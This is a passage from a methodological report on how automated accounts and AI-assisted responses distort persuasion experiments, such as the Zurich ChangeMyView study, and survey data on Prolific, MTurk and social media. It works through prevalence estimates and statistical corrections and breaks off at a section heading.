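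These thresholds are low, but they overstate the case for scepticism, because automated posters read human comments as well. If they gave deltas freely to everyone, the baseline would also have risen. Suppose that 16% of posters were automated, and that comments in the baseline were spread evenly over all posters. Even if human posters never awarded another human a delta, the automated ones could have rewarded no more than about 17% of the human comments on their posts, or the baseline would exceed 0.027. To account for the gap, automated posters would therefore have to favour comments written by the researchers' AI over everyone else's, rather than accept any argument.

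Automated posters could have favored the AI's replies for two reasons. A language model had picked each reply as the best of 16, and an automated poster running on a similar model might prefer the same replies. The model trained on human comments did worst of the three, which is consistent with this explanation, though its arguments may simply have been weaker. Alternatively, an automated poster might have been instructed to award one delta per post, to the first substantial reply. This would add very little to the baseline, because a popular post attracts many comments and only one would get a delta, but that delta would often go to the AI, which tended to reply early. The researchers' check on timing counts against this second explanation, and there is no direct evidence for either.

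### A contaminated human baseline

Automation among the rival commenters usually has the opposite effect. Suppose that 10% of the comments in the baseline came from people who had pasted the post into a chatbot, and that those comments succeeded at the 0.168 rate of the Generic condition. The same formula then gives a rate for comments that humans wrote themselves:

(0.027 − 0.10 × 0.168) / 0.90 = 0.011

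The Generic AI would then be about 15 times as successful as an unaided human, compared with about six times in the published figures. The study would therefore have understated the AI's advantage.

If comments from chatbots succeeded at a rate of 0.168, they cannot have made up more than 16% of the baseline, because a larger share would make the human rate negative. They probably did worse than the researchers' system, which could choose among 16 drafts. If they succeeded at the Community Aligned rate of 0.090, the same 10% contamination would put the unaided human rate at 0.020.

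Crude scripts have the opposite effect. If 10% of the comments came from scripts that never won anything, the real human rate was 0.030, so the study overstated the AI's lead only slightly.

AI-assisted users can distort the comparison with individual users more easily than the comparison of averages. The Personalization condition beat all but 0.6% of frequent commenters. A handful of AI-assisted users would hardly change the forum's average rate, but they could fill the top percentile of the ranking, and an AI that matched them would only be matching other AI. Ranking users by their comments from the year before the experiment does not prevent this, because chatbots were already in wide use by then.

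*I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of how language models persuade, uses a collection of ChangeMyView discussions from before 2016, too early for any large language model to have written them. After cleaning, the collection contains 20,151 posts and almost 1.2 million comments. An evaluator could compare the delta rate for direct replies in that collection with a current rate. A difference would be hard to interpret, though, because the forum's users, topics and habits in awarding deltas may all have changed in ten years. Simple scripted accounts also existed before 2016. The old rate is best used to check whether the current baseline is plausible.

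### From flagged accounts to automated accounts

All of this arithmetic needs a value for p, but a detector supplies only the share of accounts that it flagged. An evaluator who knows the detector's sensitivity and specificity can relate the two:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

The first part covers automated accounts that the detector caught and the second covers humans it flagged by mistake. Solving for prevalence gives

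prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Zhang and colleagues found that 6.0% of respondents on Prolific failed at least one of their five best tests for AI agents. In person, 2.4% failed, which means a specificity of 97.6%. The tests caught every agent that ran from a simple prompt, a sensitivity of 100%. From these figures, the estimated prevalence of agents on Prolific is (0.060 + 0.976 − 1) / (1 + 0.976 − 1), or 3.7%. The tests caught one agent with better instructions and some human help only 66.7% of the time. If all the agents on Prolific were like that one, the estimate would rise to 5.6%.

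Both numbers are uncertain. The 2.4% is five people out of 211, and the researchers could not statistically distinguish Prolific's 6.0% from it, so the true prevalence may be close to zero. They also warn that online participants sometimes look up answers or paste text, which can make a human fail the check. The formula corrects for the detector's errors on the people it was validated on. If the people in the study behave differently, the specificity is wrong and so is the corrected result.

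When automation is rare, small errors in a detector's specificity can greatly change the estimated prevalence. Suppose a text detector flags 8% of the original posters on a forum, and its makers report a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. The corrected prevalence is 5.5%. If the specificity on this forum is actually 93%, perhaps because many users write stiffly in a second language, the prevalence is 1.9%. If it is 97%, the prevalence is 8.8%. In the ChangeMyView case, moving from a prevalence of 1.9% to 8.8% would lower the lower limit on the human delta rate from 0.164 to 0.101. An evaluator should carry the whole range through to the final estimate. If the flagged share is below the false-positive rate, the corrected prevalence is negative, which suggests that the specificity came from the wrong population.

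The error rates have to come from cases whose origin is certain. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) had 161 Prolific workers summarise scientific abstracts. The researchers trained their detector on summaries that crowdworkers had written before language models were available and on summaries that the researchers generated with GPT-4 and ChatGPT. For the forum, the pre-2016 ChangeMyView comments could supply at least the human-written examples.

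The formula is still needed after the flagged cases are removed. If 100 of 1,000 participants are automated, a detector with a sensitivity of 66.7% and a specificity of 97.6% removes about 67 automated participants and 22 humans. Of the roughly 912 participants who remain, about 3.7% are automated, and these are the ones that most resemble people.

### The deleted posts

The Zurich researchers dropped 583 of their 1,061 posts because those posts had been deleted, and that proportion is larger than any plausible share of bots. Alpert and Adams list deleted posts among the things the study failed to control for. The researchers did account for them by leaving them out, but that solves the problem only if the deleted posts resembled the others.

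Deleted posts may differ from the posts that remain. A poster who loses an argument badly may delete the post without awarding a delta, so failed and successful attempts at persuasion would have different chances of staying in the sample. If moderators remove posts whose authors refuse to engage, the remaining posters are more persuadable. Excluding deleted posts may also have changed the share of automated posters. It would have lowered that share if Reddit or the moderators took down posts from accounts they recognised as bots, but raised it if people deleted posts they regretted while agents left theirs up.

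If every deleted post is counted as a failure, and each condition lost the same proportion of its posts, the AI's three delta rates fall to about 0.081, 0.076 and 0.041. These are still higher than the published baseline of 0.027 for human commenters, but by a factor of one and a half to three instead of three to six. Applying the same rule to human comments would lower the baseline too.

According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* (2025), the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, a rate of 0.077. They can have won no more than about 86 of those deltas in the 478 analysed posts, since even the best condition had a rate of 0.180. At least 51 deltas therefore came from comments outside the analysis, but those comments succeeded much less often than the ones inside it. The comparison is rough, because the released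 archive includes comments in five forums and on more than 1,500 threads, so the accounts were evidently doing things that the abstract leaves out. It still suggests that the choice of posts raised the headline rates considerably.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) takes a more principled approach. It tested conversations with an AI about the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk. The model's training data predated the killing, and in 37 conversations it told people that Kirk had not been killed. The researchers kept these conversations in the main analysis because only people assigned to talk to the AI could have had one, so removing them would have made that group no longer comparable with the others. They then repeated the analysis without 34 of these conversations to see whether the results changed, and calculated Lee bounds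 on the smaller sample.

Lee bounds show how far selective losses could have moved a difference between randomised groups. The analyst trims the group that kept more of its members until both groups have kept the same proportion, once by removing the members with the best outcomes and once by removing those with the worst. The method assumes that the treatment either only pushes members out or only keeps them in. Suppose two conditions on a forum each start with 350 posts, and 175 survive in the first and 140 in the second. If the first has 30 deltas, its rate is 0.171. Trimming 35 posts could remove all of the deltas or none of them, so the bounds on that rate are 0 and 0.214. When success is rare and the groups lose different numbers of posts, the bounds are too wide to be of much use. The Zurich abstract does not give deletions by condition, so nobody can calculate the bounds for that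 experiment. They would not help with the human baseline anyway, because the human comments were not randomly assigned.

### Unequal contamination and linked participants

Randomisation spreads automated participants evenly across groups at the start of a study, but it can't keep the groups balanced if the conditions affect who hands over to an AI. In a hypothetical study, one group talks to a persuasive chatbot for ten minutes and another reads a short text with the same arguments. Because the conversation is tedious, 12% of the first group delegate it to an agent, compared with 4% of the readers. In both groups, humans move five points towards the argument and agents move twenty. The average shift is 6.8 points in the chatbot group and 5.6 in the text group. The evaluator therefore finds that conversation is 1.2 points more persuasive than text, although the two persuade humans equally.

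When the humans do not differ between groups, the spurious effect is the difference in the share of automated participants multiplied by the difference between automated and human outcomes. A difference of eight percentage points in that share was enough here. An evaluator should report the flagged share separately for each condition, since an overall rate of 8% would have hidden the problem. Removing the flagged participants can also bias the comparison. If the longer task drove more people to use AI, those who completed it without AI are a more patient group than the readers.

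Participants on a forum also affect one another, which statisticians call interference. A ChangeMyView poster sees AI and human comments side by side. If the AI makes the decisive point first and wins the delta, a human who makes it an hour later may get nothing, so the experiment itself lowers the rate at which humans earn deltas. The Zurich researchers compared this rate during the experiment with the previous year's and found no significant difference (p = 0.10). That rules out a drastic change across the forum, but it is weaker evidence about the posts where the AI commented, which is where any displacement would have happened.

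Automated accounts make interference worse because one person can control many of them. The confidence intervals in the Zurich abstract treat the 478 posts as separate decisions. Suppose one operator ran the accounts behind 48 of those posts with the same instructions. The AI could gain 48 deltas if the operator told the accounts to be agreeable but would gain none if they were told to stand firm, so one sentence in a prompt could move the overall rate by ten percentage points. Those 48 posts would be statistically closer to one observation than to 48, and the real uncertainty would be larger than the intervals suggest. Scripted upvotes create a similar link between decisions, since human readers notice what seems popular.

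### Two simulations that point in opposite directions

Researchers have simulated what AI-assisted responses do to the results of online studies, and Sehgal and colleagues set two of the simulations side by side. In one, contamination of 10% shrank an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. In the other, contamination of only 4.4% made an effect grow by 2.3 percentage points. The mixture formula helps explain how both can be right. Applied to the difference between two equally contaminated groups, it becomes

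observed effect = (1 − p) × human effect + p × automated effect

The first simulation comes from *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had recorded keystrokes in three Prolific studies with 928 participants, and concluded that about 9% had submitted answers they could not have typed themselves. If the treatment has no effect on such answers, 10% contamination leaves 90% of the original effect, which matches the drop from 0.40 to 0.36. The sample a study needs is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so an effect 10% smaller takes about 23% more participants to detect. The researchers put the increase at up to 30%. AI-assisted participants also scored as much as 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others, which widens the spread of scores and makes a treatment effect harder to detect.

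Westwood and Frederick produced the second simulation. If both groups were equally contaminated, 4.4% contamination would add 2.3 points only if the effect on automated participants exceeded the effect on humans by about 52 points. In Westwood's own experiment on military strikes, the difference was 25 points, which at 4.4% would add 1.1 points. Either the simulated answers followed the hypothesis even more closely than the agent in that experiment did, or the contamination differed between the groups. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the documentation is missing, as Rothschild and colleagues complained.

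Both biases are proportional to the contamination rate. Sehgal and colleagues found AI assistance in 1% of the Prolific submissions they observed. At that rate, the first effect would fall from 0.40 to 0.396, and the second would grow by about half a point. A study with few participants could not detect either change. But an evaluator comparing two versions of a model may be looking for a difference of a point or two, and then a half-point bias would matter.

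At the end of a survey of real respondents, Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, against 0.86 among people tested in person. When the researchers removed the 41% of MTurk respondents who had failed the AI tests, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person figure. These figures imply that the removed respondents averaged about 3.9. This question was unusually likely to show a shift, because people who cheat with AI presumably also approve of it. The gap could therefore have come from people using AI rather than from software answering on its own.

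For persuasion, the direction of the bias is hard to predict. According to Dartmouth, Westwood's agent remembers its earlier answers, which should make it slow to change its stated opinion. But it can also guess the hypothesis, which should make it shift its opinion to fit. An evaluator could measure the net effect by running several common agents through the study and recording how far each one moves. The evaluator could then use a measured value for the automated effect instead of a guess, at least for the agents tested.

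## How much crowdwork and survey data comes from AI

To correct a contaminated result, an evaluator needs to know how common AI use is among the participants. Published estimates for crowdwork and online surveys range from near 0% to over 80%. The studies cover platforms with very different admission rules, and tasks from clicking on a scale to summarising a medical paper. Some look for AI agents, some for pasted text, and some ask participants whether they used AI.

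Some estimates of AI use measure the share of workers who have ever used it, while others measure the share of submissions affected. If a worker takes part in 1,000 studies and asks a chatbot for help in one, that worker counts fully as an AI user under the first measure but has a rate of 0.1% under the second. An evaluator usually needs the share of submissions, because each participant normally enters a study once.

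### Chat histories matched with study records

Sehgal and colleagues have the most direct evidence on AI-assisted responses, because they looked at what workers asked ChatGPT instead of inferring AI use from their answers. For an earlier, unrelated study, 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated their chat histories. In the summer of 2026, the researchers asked the same people for their Prolific records, and 408 sent usable ones. These 408 workers, who lived in the United States, Britain and Canada, made 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

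For each submission, the researchers checked whether the worker had messaged ChatGPT between starting and finishing the task. Workers had done so in 12,564 submissions, or 1.76%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then read these overlapping exchanges and judged whether ChatGPT had supplied or materially added to an answer, rather than explaining the instructions or discussing something unrelated. Luna found such help in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). The lead author labelled 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand and agreed with Luna on 88. Luna's mistakes can't have lowered the estimate by more than 0.76 percentage points, because only 1.76% of submissions had an overlapping exchange.

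Yet 68.4% of these workers had used ChatGPT for help at least once. The overall rate can still be low because the average worker had made about 1,750 submissions and so had many chances to use it. Only 13.5% of the workers used it on at least 2% of their submissions. Twenty-one people, 5% of the group, made 64.1% of the assisted submissions, and without them the overall rate falls to 0.40%. The published figures imply that these 21 used ChatGPT on only about 5.5% of their own submissions.

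In 55.1% of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied content for a subjective answer, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. This matters for persuasion research because most persuasion studies measure attitudes. The help was usually brief, however. In submissions with more than one exchange, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the time the worker spent on the study. Workers probably gave most of their other answers without help, so ChatGPT should account for less than 1% of individual answers.

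Assistance was more likely in longer and better-paid studies. An evaluation in which people argue with a chatbot for ten minutes is longer than most surveys and often pays more, so 1% may be too low for it. The researchers found no trend over the three years, even though Prolific released its first check for AI-written answers in May 2025. The check may have prevented a rise.

### What the histories leave out

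The workers in this study had agreed both to donate their chats and to share their Prolific records. Someone who routinely uses a chatbot to complete studies has a good reason to refuse. Workers who declined to share their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, but this is only mildly reassuring because the comparison excludes people who were unwilling to donate their chats. Workers may also have deleted some conversations before donating the rest.

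A larger gap is that the histories cover only ChatGPT, while 76.5% of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. If they used those services for help with studies as often as they used ChatGPT, and on different submissions, the rate of AI-assisted submissions would be about 2%. Other researchers have found a rate of 9% in particular studies. To reach that rate here, the other services would need to account for eight times as many assisted submissions as ChatGPT.

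The estimate could also be too high or too low for other reasons. Everyone in the sample used ChatGPT weekly, compared with about 63% of Prolific workers in a separate survey, so the rate for the whole platform could be lower. The total of 712,930 also includes studies that workers abandoned or were screened out of, where they had fewer questions to get help with, so the rate is lower than a researcher would see among completed responses. Nobody could check whether workers submitted what ChatGPT had written. The method detects only help from ChatGPT, so it would miss an agent running on other software.

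### What workers say when asked

In the separate survey, Sehgal and colleagues recruited 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026 without selecting them for AI use. They directly asked 504 of the workers whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.31% said yes.

The rest took part in a list experiment, which estimates how common a behavior is without any individual revealing whether they did it. Each person read two short lists of statements, such as having recently started a study without submitting it, and reported only how many in each list were true. The statement about using AI appeared in one list for about half of the people and in the other list for the rest. For each list, the difference between the average counts with and without that statement estimates the share of people for whom it was true. The two estimates averaged 14.24% (9.73% to 18.70%),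 not significantly different from the result of asking directly.

Both figures are far below the 68.4% in the chat histories. The difference in ChatGPT use doesn't explain the gap. Even if weekly users made up 63% of workers and nobody else had ever used AI, the histories would still suggest that about 43% of all workers had used it. The donors had done an unusually large number of studies, which gave them more opportunities to use AI. Workers may also forget one question they put to ChatGPT two years ago, or may not think of it as help with the study. Fear of getting caught is a less likely explanation, since anonymity raised the figure only slightly, though the interval is wide enough that some workers may have concealed their use.

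Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) had reported a much higher figure in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, where 34% of participants said they had used language models to answer open-ended survey questions. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the sample was about 800 Prolific users. About a quarter said they sometimes used AI for help with writing, and less than 10% said they used it very frequently. The most common reason for using it was difficulty expressing their thoughts, while those who never used it tended to call it cheating or a disservice to the research. The researchers promised participants that admitting AI use would not affect their eligibility for future studies.

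The chat histories show no fall in AI use, so the difference between 34% and 11% should not be read as one. The two figures come from differently worded questions and different groups of people. Disapproval of AI use may also have grown, so that fewer people admit to it.

### AI assistance rarely costs a worker the payment

Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7% of the others. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed that 61 of the assisted submissions were for studies whose instructions prohibited AI. Researchers made a payment decision on 60 of these and paid for them all. They may not have noticed the AI use, or may have approved everything by default.

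A worker's approval rate is a poor filter for AI use, although researchers often recruit by it. Xu and Malkin admitted only people with approval rates above 98% and still flagged most of their MTurk participants.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, mostly in natural language processing. Of the 100 who had collected free text through crowdwork, 44 had observed AI use, and the share rose to 60% among those with more than five years' experience. Most of the 44 relied on writing style or suspiciously fast completion to identify AI-written answers, and five had used automated detection tools. Over half excluded the suspect answers, but 13.6% kept them and treated them like any others. The 44% is a share of researchers and can't be compared with a share of participants, because a researcher who has run fifty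 studies is counted even if they spotted only one AI-written answer.

Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey about AI use in surveys.

### How many agents complete surveys

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues ran the largest comparison of how often agents complete whole surveys, with 5,200 respondents across 13 samples. They flagged 11% to 16% of respondents as agents in the MTurk sample and at most 1% in the other 12.

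They relied mainly on an automated check developed by Prolific. Retraction Watch reports that in a test, the check correctly classified all 125 agent completions and all 124 human completions. The agent completions were 25 each from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and an agent built by Prolific. At 95% confidence, these results are consistent with the check missing up to about 2.4% of agents and wrongly flagging a similar share of humans. If it flags 1% of a sample, all of those flags could therefore be false alarms, and the sample could contain no agents.

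There could be many more agents than that if the check misses software that nobody tested. If it catches only a tenth of the agents in use, a flagged share of 1% means a prevalence of 10%, even if every flag is correct. If it can't detect one type of agent at all, the count contains no information about that type. The test included 125 runs, but the 25 runs of each product share that product's weaknesses, so it is closer to a trial of five agents than of 125. The human completions came from people with high approval ratings, and ordinary participants might set off more false alarms.

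Gordon and his co-authors infer from a second piece of evidence that they had caught traditional scripted bots. The flagged responses showed low consistency, poor comprehension and dishonesty, whereas three AI chatbots that the researchers ran through the survey outperformed humans on nearly every measure. That inference is sensible, but we can't tell from it how many agents the check missed, because an agent that passed would look like an unusually conscientious participant.

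Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors, and a third author used to advise the company. The remaining authors told Retraction Watch that Prolific had not paid them. Natalia Pinzón, who studies survey data integrity at the University of California, Davis, and was not involved in the research, called it rigorous. Outsiders still can't test the check, which was Westwood's objection.

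In an independent comparison, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues recruited between 76 and 205 people from each of seven platforms and counted everyone who failed at least one of five tests for AI. The failure rate was 6.0% on Prolific, 8.6% on Verasight, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect, 11.8% on Cint Theorem, 14.3% on Clickworker, 19.6% on a Qualtrics panel and 41.0% on MTurk, which they reached through CloudResearch. Of the people who took the survey in person, 2.4% also failed.

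These rates are higher than Gordon's partly because the tests also catch people who look up answers or paste text, and because false alarms add up across the five tests. On the typing test alone, which no in-person participant failed, the failure rate was 1.5% on Prolific and 11.8% on the Qualtrics panel. If agents caused most of the Qualtrics failures, that panel would have far more agents than Gordon found anywhere outside MTurk. The two studies' results are consistent if the failures came from people pasting text instead.

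Zhang, Walatka and their colleagues think it unlikely that many sophisticated agents went undetected. They invited experts to build agents that could evade their tests. The tests caught all six agents built by experts who didn't know what the tests were. A seventh expert, who knew the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that evaded them, but at a cost that would make the fraud unprofitable. The team also examined how the platforms with low failure rates admit members, and concluded that their procedures seem to rule out launching many agents at once. The study, which Prolific didn't fund, supports a low figure for Prolific.

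### Pasted text and missing keystrokes

Other studies look for text that a participant didn't type. Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey on drone privacy in July and August 2025, with 50 participants on Prolific and 49 on MTurk. They flagged anyone who copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from outside it, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk.

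Both samples were small. The Prolific figure represents four people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 19%. The MTurk interval runs from about 70% to 93%, so chance can't account for the gap between the platforms. But the MTurk participants may not all have been separate people. 40.8% of them had closely related internet addresses, which may indicate coordination, while no Prolific participants did. If a few operators ran many of the accounts, the true uncertainty is larger.

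Xu and Malkin's 83.7% includes every participant they judged to have used AI for at least one open-ended answer, so it doesn't show that AI produced most of the data. They also had no independent way to confirm any case. Across both platforms, only 67.4% of the flagged participants answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answer that question correctly, so many flagged participants had probably pasted AI text into the open questions and clicked through the rest carelessly. If an evaluator measured persuasion on a rating scale, such people would contribute random clicks rather than a language model's opinions, and random clicks weaken the measured effect. Xu and Malkin found no sign that anyone had used an AI agent.

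Asher and colleagues used a finer method and a larger sample, and found a rate of about 9% among 928 Prolific participants. Between May and July 2025, they looked for people who had pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer. They then compared the keystrokes with the final text by hand to see whether the person could have typed it. The rate was this high despite the studies' measures to deter cheating.

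Keystrokes can show that text came from elsewhere but not from where, so the researchers describe these answers as consistent with AI assistance "or other forms of outsourced responding". Some of the 9% may be ordinary fraud. The flagged participants answered questionnaires less consistently than others and were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, which may mean that one person was answering for several accounts.

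Sehgal and colleagues describe the 4.4% in Westwood and Frederick's letter as the rate of AI assistance assumed in a simulation, so it is safer to treat it as an assumption than as a measured prevalence.

### Where the figure of one third comes from

A widely quoted estimate that about a third of crowdworkers use AI dates from summer 2023, when Veselovsky and colleagues had Prolific workers summarise medical abstracts. They got 33.3%, 35.2% or 35.4%, depending on how they converted the scores from their AI-text classifier into a rate.

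The summarization task was chosen because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model, so the resulting rate of AI use is closer to a worst case than to an average. Lin also associates rates near one third with text-heavy crowdwork. The classifier does seem to have detected real AI use. It had no information about pasting, yet it labelled 55% of the summaries as synthetic when workers had pasted text and 9% when they had not.

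In a second experiment three weeks later, the same team recruited 720 workers and measured AI use in three ways. The preprint, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, reports that among workers who faced no restrictions, the classifier estimated AI use at 27.6%, while 15.8% admitted it when asked. Strict signs of AI use, such as leftover text from ChatGPT's web page or an impossibly fast completion, identified 10.9%. The task, platform and workers were the same, so the choice of method alone changed the estimate by a factor of two and a half.

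The highest figure from outside MTurk comes from Rilla and colleagues, who report "evidently LLM-mediated responses" in up to 45% of submissions in their lab's own work. These responses were recognisable by wordy summaries of the instructions or by phrases no human would use. Xu and Malkin interpret the 45% as the share of participants who copied or pasted text, which would make it an upper limit on LLM use. The figure is also a worst case, since it is reported as "up to" 45%.

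### Asking people not to use AI, and making it harder

The second experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues mainly tested ways to prevent workers from using AI. Some workers read a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, some read a vaguer request to write in their own words, and the rest read neither. Independently of these requests, the researchers disabled copy and paste for some workers and showed others the abstract as an image, which made it harder to feed to a chatbot.

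According to the classifier, the direct request alone lowered AI use from 27.6% to 24.0%, and disabling copy and paste alone lowered it to 24.1%. Combining the two lowered it to 15.8%, and combining the direct request with the image lowered it to 15.9%. The vague request made little difference. The best combinations removed a little over two fifths of the AI use and left nearly one worker in six using it, though later coverage often reports that they cut AI use in half.

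The direct request had a much larger effect on what people admitted. Among workers who faced no obstacle to copying, self-reported use was 15.8% without the request and 3.0% with it, while the classifier's estimate hardly changed. Each group had only about 80 people, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Most likely, many workers used AI anyway and didn't admit it. A researcher who forbids AI and then asks about it may therefore underestimate how many people used it.

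Prevention also had drawbacks. Workers who read the direct request included fewer of the important keywords in their summaries. Disabling copy and paste removes one of the best signs of AI use.

Xu and Malkin had less conclusive results. When they asked Prolific participants to agree to do the survey without AI, the flagged share fell from 8% (four people) to 0%, but the change was not statistically significant. In a ten-minute version without this request, the share was 2% (one person). Across all three Prolific groups, five of 150 participants were flagged.

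On MTurk, Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste for a further 51 participants and estimated that at least 27.5% of them still used AI. This figure isn't comparable to the 83.7% estimated with pasting enabled, because the usual evidence of pasting was no longer available. Almost 30% of the participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation, and 13.7% sent no keystroke data, apparently because they had tampered with the page. They recommend leaving copy and paste enabled and recording its use.

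### Comparing the estimates

| Study | Where and when | What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues, chat histories | Prolific, December 2022 to February 2026 | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1.00% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, chat histories | Same | Weekly ChatGPT users who ever had such help | 68.4% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, survey | Prolific, July 2026 | Workers who report ever using AI | 11.3% asked directly, 14.2% by list experiment |
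| Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues | Platforms other than MTurk, published 2026 | Respondents flagged as agents | 1% or less |
| Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues | MTurk, published 2026 | Respondents flagged as agents | 11–16% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Prolific, published 2026 | Respondents failing any of five AI tests | 6.0% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | MTurk, published 2026 | Respondents failing any of five AI tests | 41.0% |
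| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July to August 2025 | Participants flagged for pasting or admitting AI use | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, July to August 2025 | Participants flagged for pasting or admitting AI use | 83.7% |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific, May to July 2025 | Participants whose text didn't match their keystrokes | About 9% |
| Westwood and Frederick | One platform, published 2026 | AI assistance assumed in a simulation | 4.4% |
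| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | Summaries classified as AI-written | 33–35% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Prolific, published 2025 | Participants who report using AI for open-ended answers | 34% |
| Rilla and colleagues | Their own lab's studies, published 2025 | Submissions that looked AI-mediated | Up to 45% |
| Velutharambath and colleagues | Researchers, August 2025 to March 2026 | Researchers who had noticed AI use in their data | 44% |

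There is more AI on MTurk than on Prolific. Three teams each used a single method on both platforms, and each found a rate on MTurk at least several times higher. The amount on MTurk is far less certain, with estimates from 11% to 84%, partly because Gordon's team looked for agents while Xu and Malkin counted any participant with even one pasted answer. Bad data from people can also be mistaken for automation. The Association for Psychological Science recalls a 2022 paper, from before ChatGPT, in which researchers judged less than 3% of the questionnaire responses to be human and blamed bots for the rest. Later researchers attributed most of the poor answers to people.

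Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) also matters less to new research than it did. It closed to new customers on 30 July 2026. SentiSense's *Amazon is shutting Mechanical Turk on September 30 after 21 years* (2026) reports that Amazon later decided to close it altogether, although the July notice had said existing users would not be affected.

The Prolific figures of 68.4% and 1.00% describe the same 408 people and differ only in what the researchers counted. That does not explain the gap between 1% and 9%, because each participant in a single study makes one submission, so Asher's share of participants is also a share of submissions. Part of this gap is probably real and comes from the task. Sehgal's figure averages everything workers did on the platform, including many studies with little to write, whereas Asher's method requires participants to write something. If a tenth of all studies had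 an AI rate of 9% and the others had almost none, the average would be about 1%. The rest of the gap may come from method, because the keystroke records also catch help from other chatbots and other people, which the ChatGPT histories miss.

The apparent decline in AI use from one third in 2023 to 1% in 2026 is probably not real. Veselovsky's team chose a task that lends itself to AI use, and the chat histories, which cover most of the period in between, show no detectable trend. No one seems to have repeated the summarising task on Prolific with current models, which would be the obvious way to check.

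For a persuasion study on a well-managed panel, it is reasonable to start by assuming that AI shaped between 1% and 10% of the submissions. The share is likely to be nearer 10% if participants write arguments or chat at length, and nearer 1% if they read a message and move a slider. Almost all of these submissions would come from people using AI for help rather than from AI agents. An evaluator who wants to detect a difference of a point or two between models would have to measure AI use in the study itself, because this estimate is too rough for that purpose.

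None of these numbers applies to a study that anyone can join. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a podiatry survey in Western Australia that opened in September 2025. The researchers promoted it through professional networks and social media and expected about 60 responses. They received 32 in the first three weeks, but in the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334. They suspected that AI had generated the majority, though they had no confirmed cases to check this against, and one person with a script could have sent hundreds of the responses. Field evaluations of persuasion take place on the same kind of open network where the survey's link had circulated.

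## How many social media accounts are automated

On a forum or a social network, outsiders see only what accounts do in public, whereas a recruitment company can at least check who opened an account. Estimates of automation come from four kinds of evidence. Some researchers train a classifier on accounts that people have labelled as bots or humans. This counts accounts that resemble known bots, so it misses new kinds. Others collect reports from users, which cover only the bots that users notice. Platforms announce how many accounts they remove, which leaves out the accounts they failed to catch. Companies that sell AI-text detectors run them on posts, which gives the share of posts flagged as AI-written, not the share of accounts that are automated.

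### The Twitter estimate of 9% to 15%

The best-known estimate, from a 2017 paper by Onur Varol and colleagues, is that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. That paper appeared five years before ChatGPT and six before Twitter became X. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting bots that run on language models, still cites the estimate in the present tense.

Varol's team trained a classifier on two collections of labelled accounts, one in which decoy accounts had attracted the bots and one in which people had judged each account by hand. The team then scored about 14 million English-language accounts that posted roughly once a day or more, and counted as bots those above the cut-off that best separated the labelled bots from the labelled humans. The estimated share of bots ranged from 9% to 15%, depending on the proportions in which the two collections were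 mixed. This range shows how much the estimate depended on the training labels, not its sampling error, and it does not cover accounts that rarely posted.

The public could use a closely related classifier through Botometer, a free web service run by Indiana University. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) explains how it worked. A user entered the name of a Twitter account, and the service collected the account's recent activity and connections. From these it calculated about a thousand features, such as the timing of posts, their sentiment and the shape of the account's network, and combined them into a score from 0 to 1. Researchers usually read scores near 0 as human and scores near 1 as automated, but there is no official cut-off, so any estimate of the percentage of bots depends on the cut-off chosen. The service stopped working in July 2023, after Twitter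 restricted outside access to its data, and the version that returned in 2024 supplies only old scores.

Estimates of the total differed even when the tool worked. In 2022, while trying to leave his deal to buy Twitter, Elon Musk claimed that 20% of accounts were bots. Twitter had long told investors that false or spam accounts made up less than 5% of the daily users it could show advertisements to. These figures could both have been roughly right, because they have different denominators and "false or spam" does not mean the same thing as automated.

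*When Nobody Around Is Real* (Yu, Wu and Lan, 2026) cites a later estimate by Ng and Carley that bots produce about 20% of social media conversation about global events. This is a share of conversation, so bots that post more count for more, and the difference from the older figure does not show that bots have become more common. If 5% of accounts were automated and each posted 4.75 times as much as a human account, they would produce 20% of the posts. Global events also attract organised campaigns, probably more than local topics do.

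### Problems with bot scores

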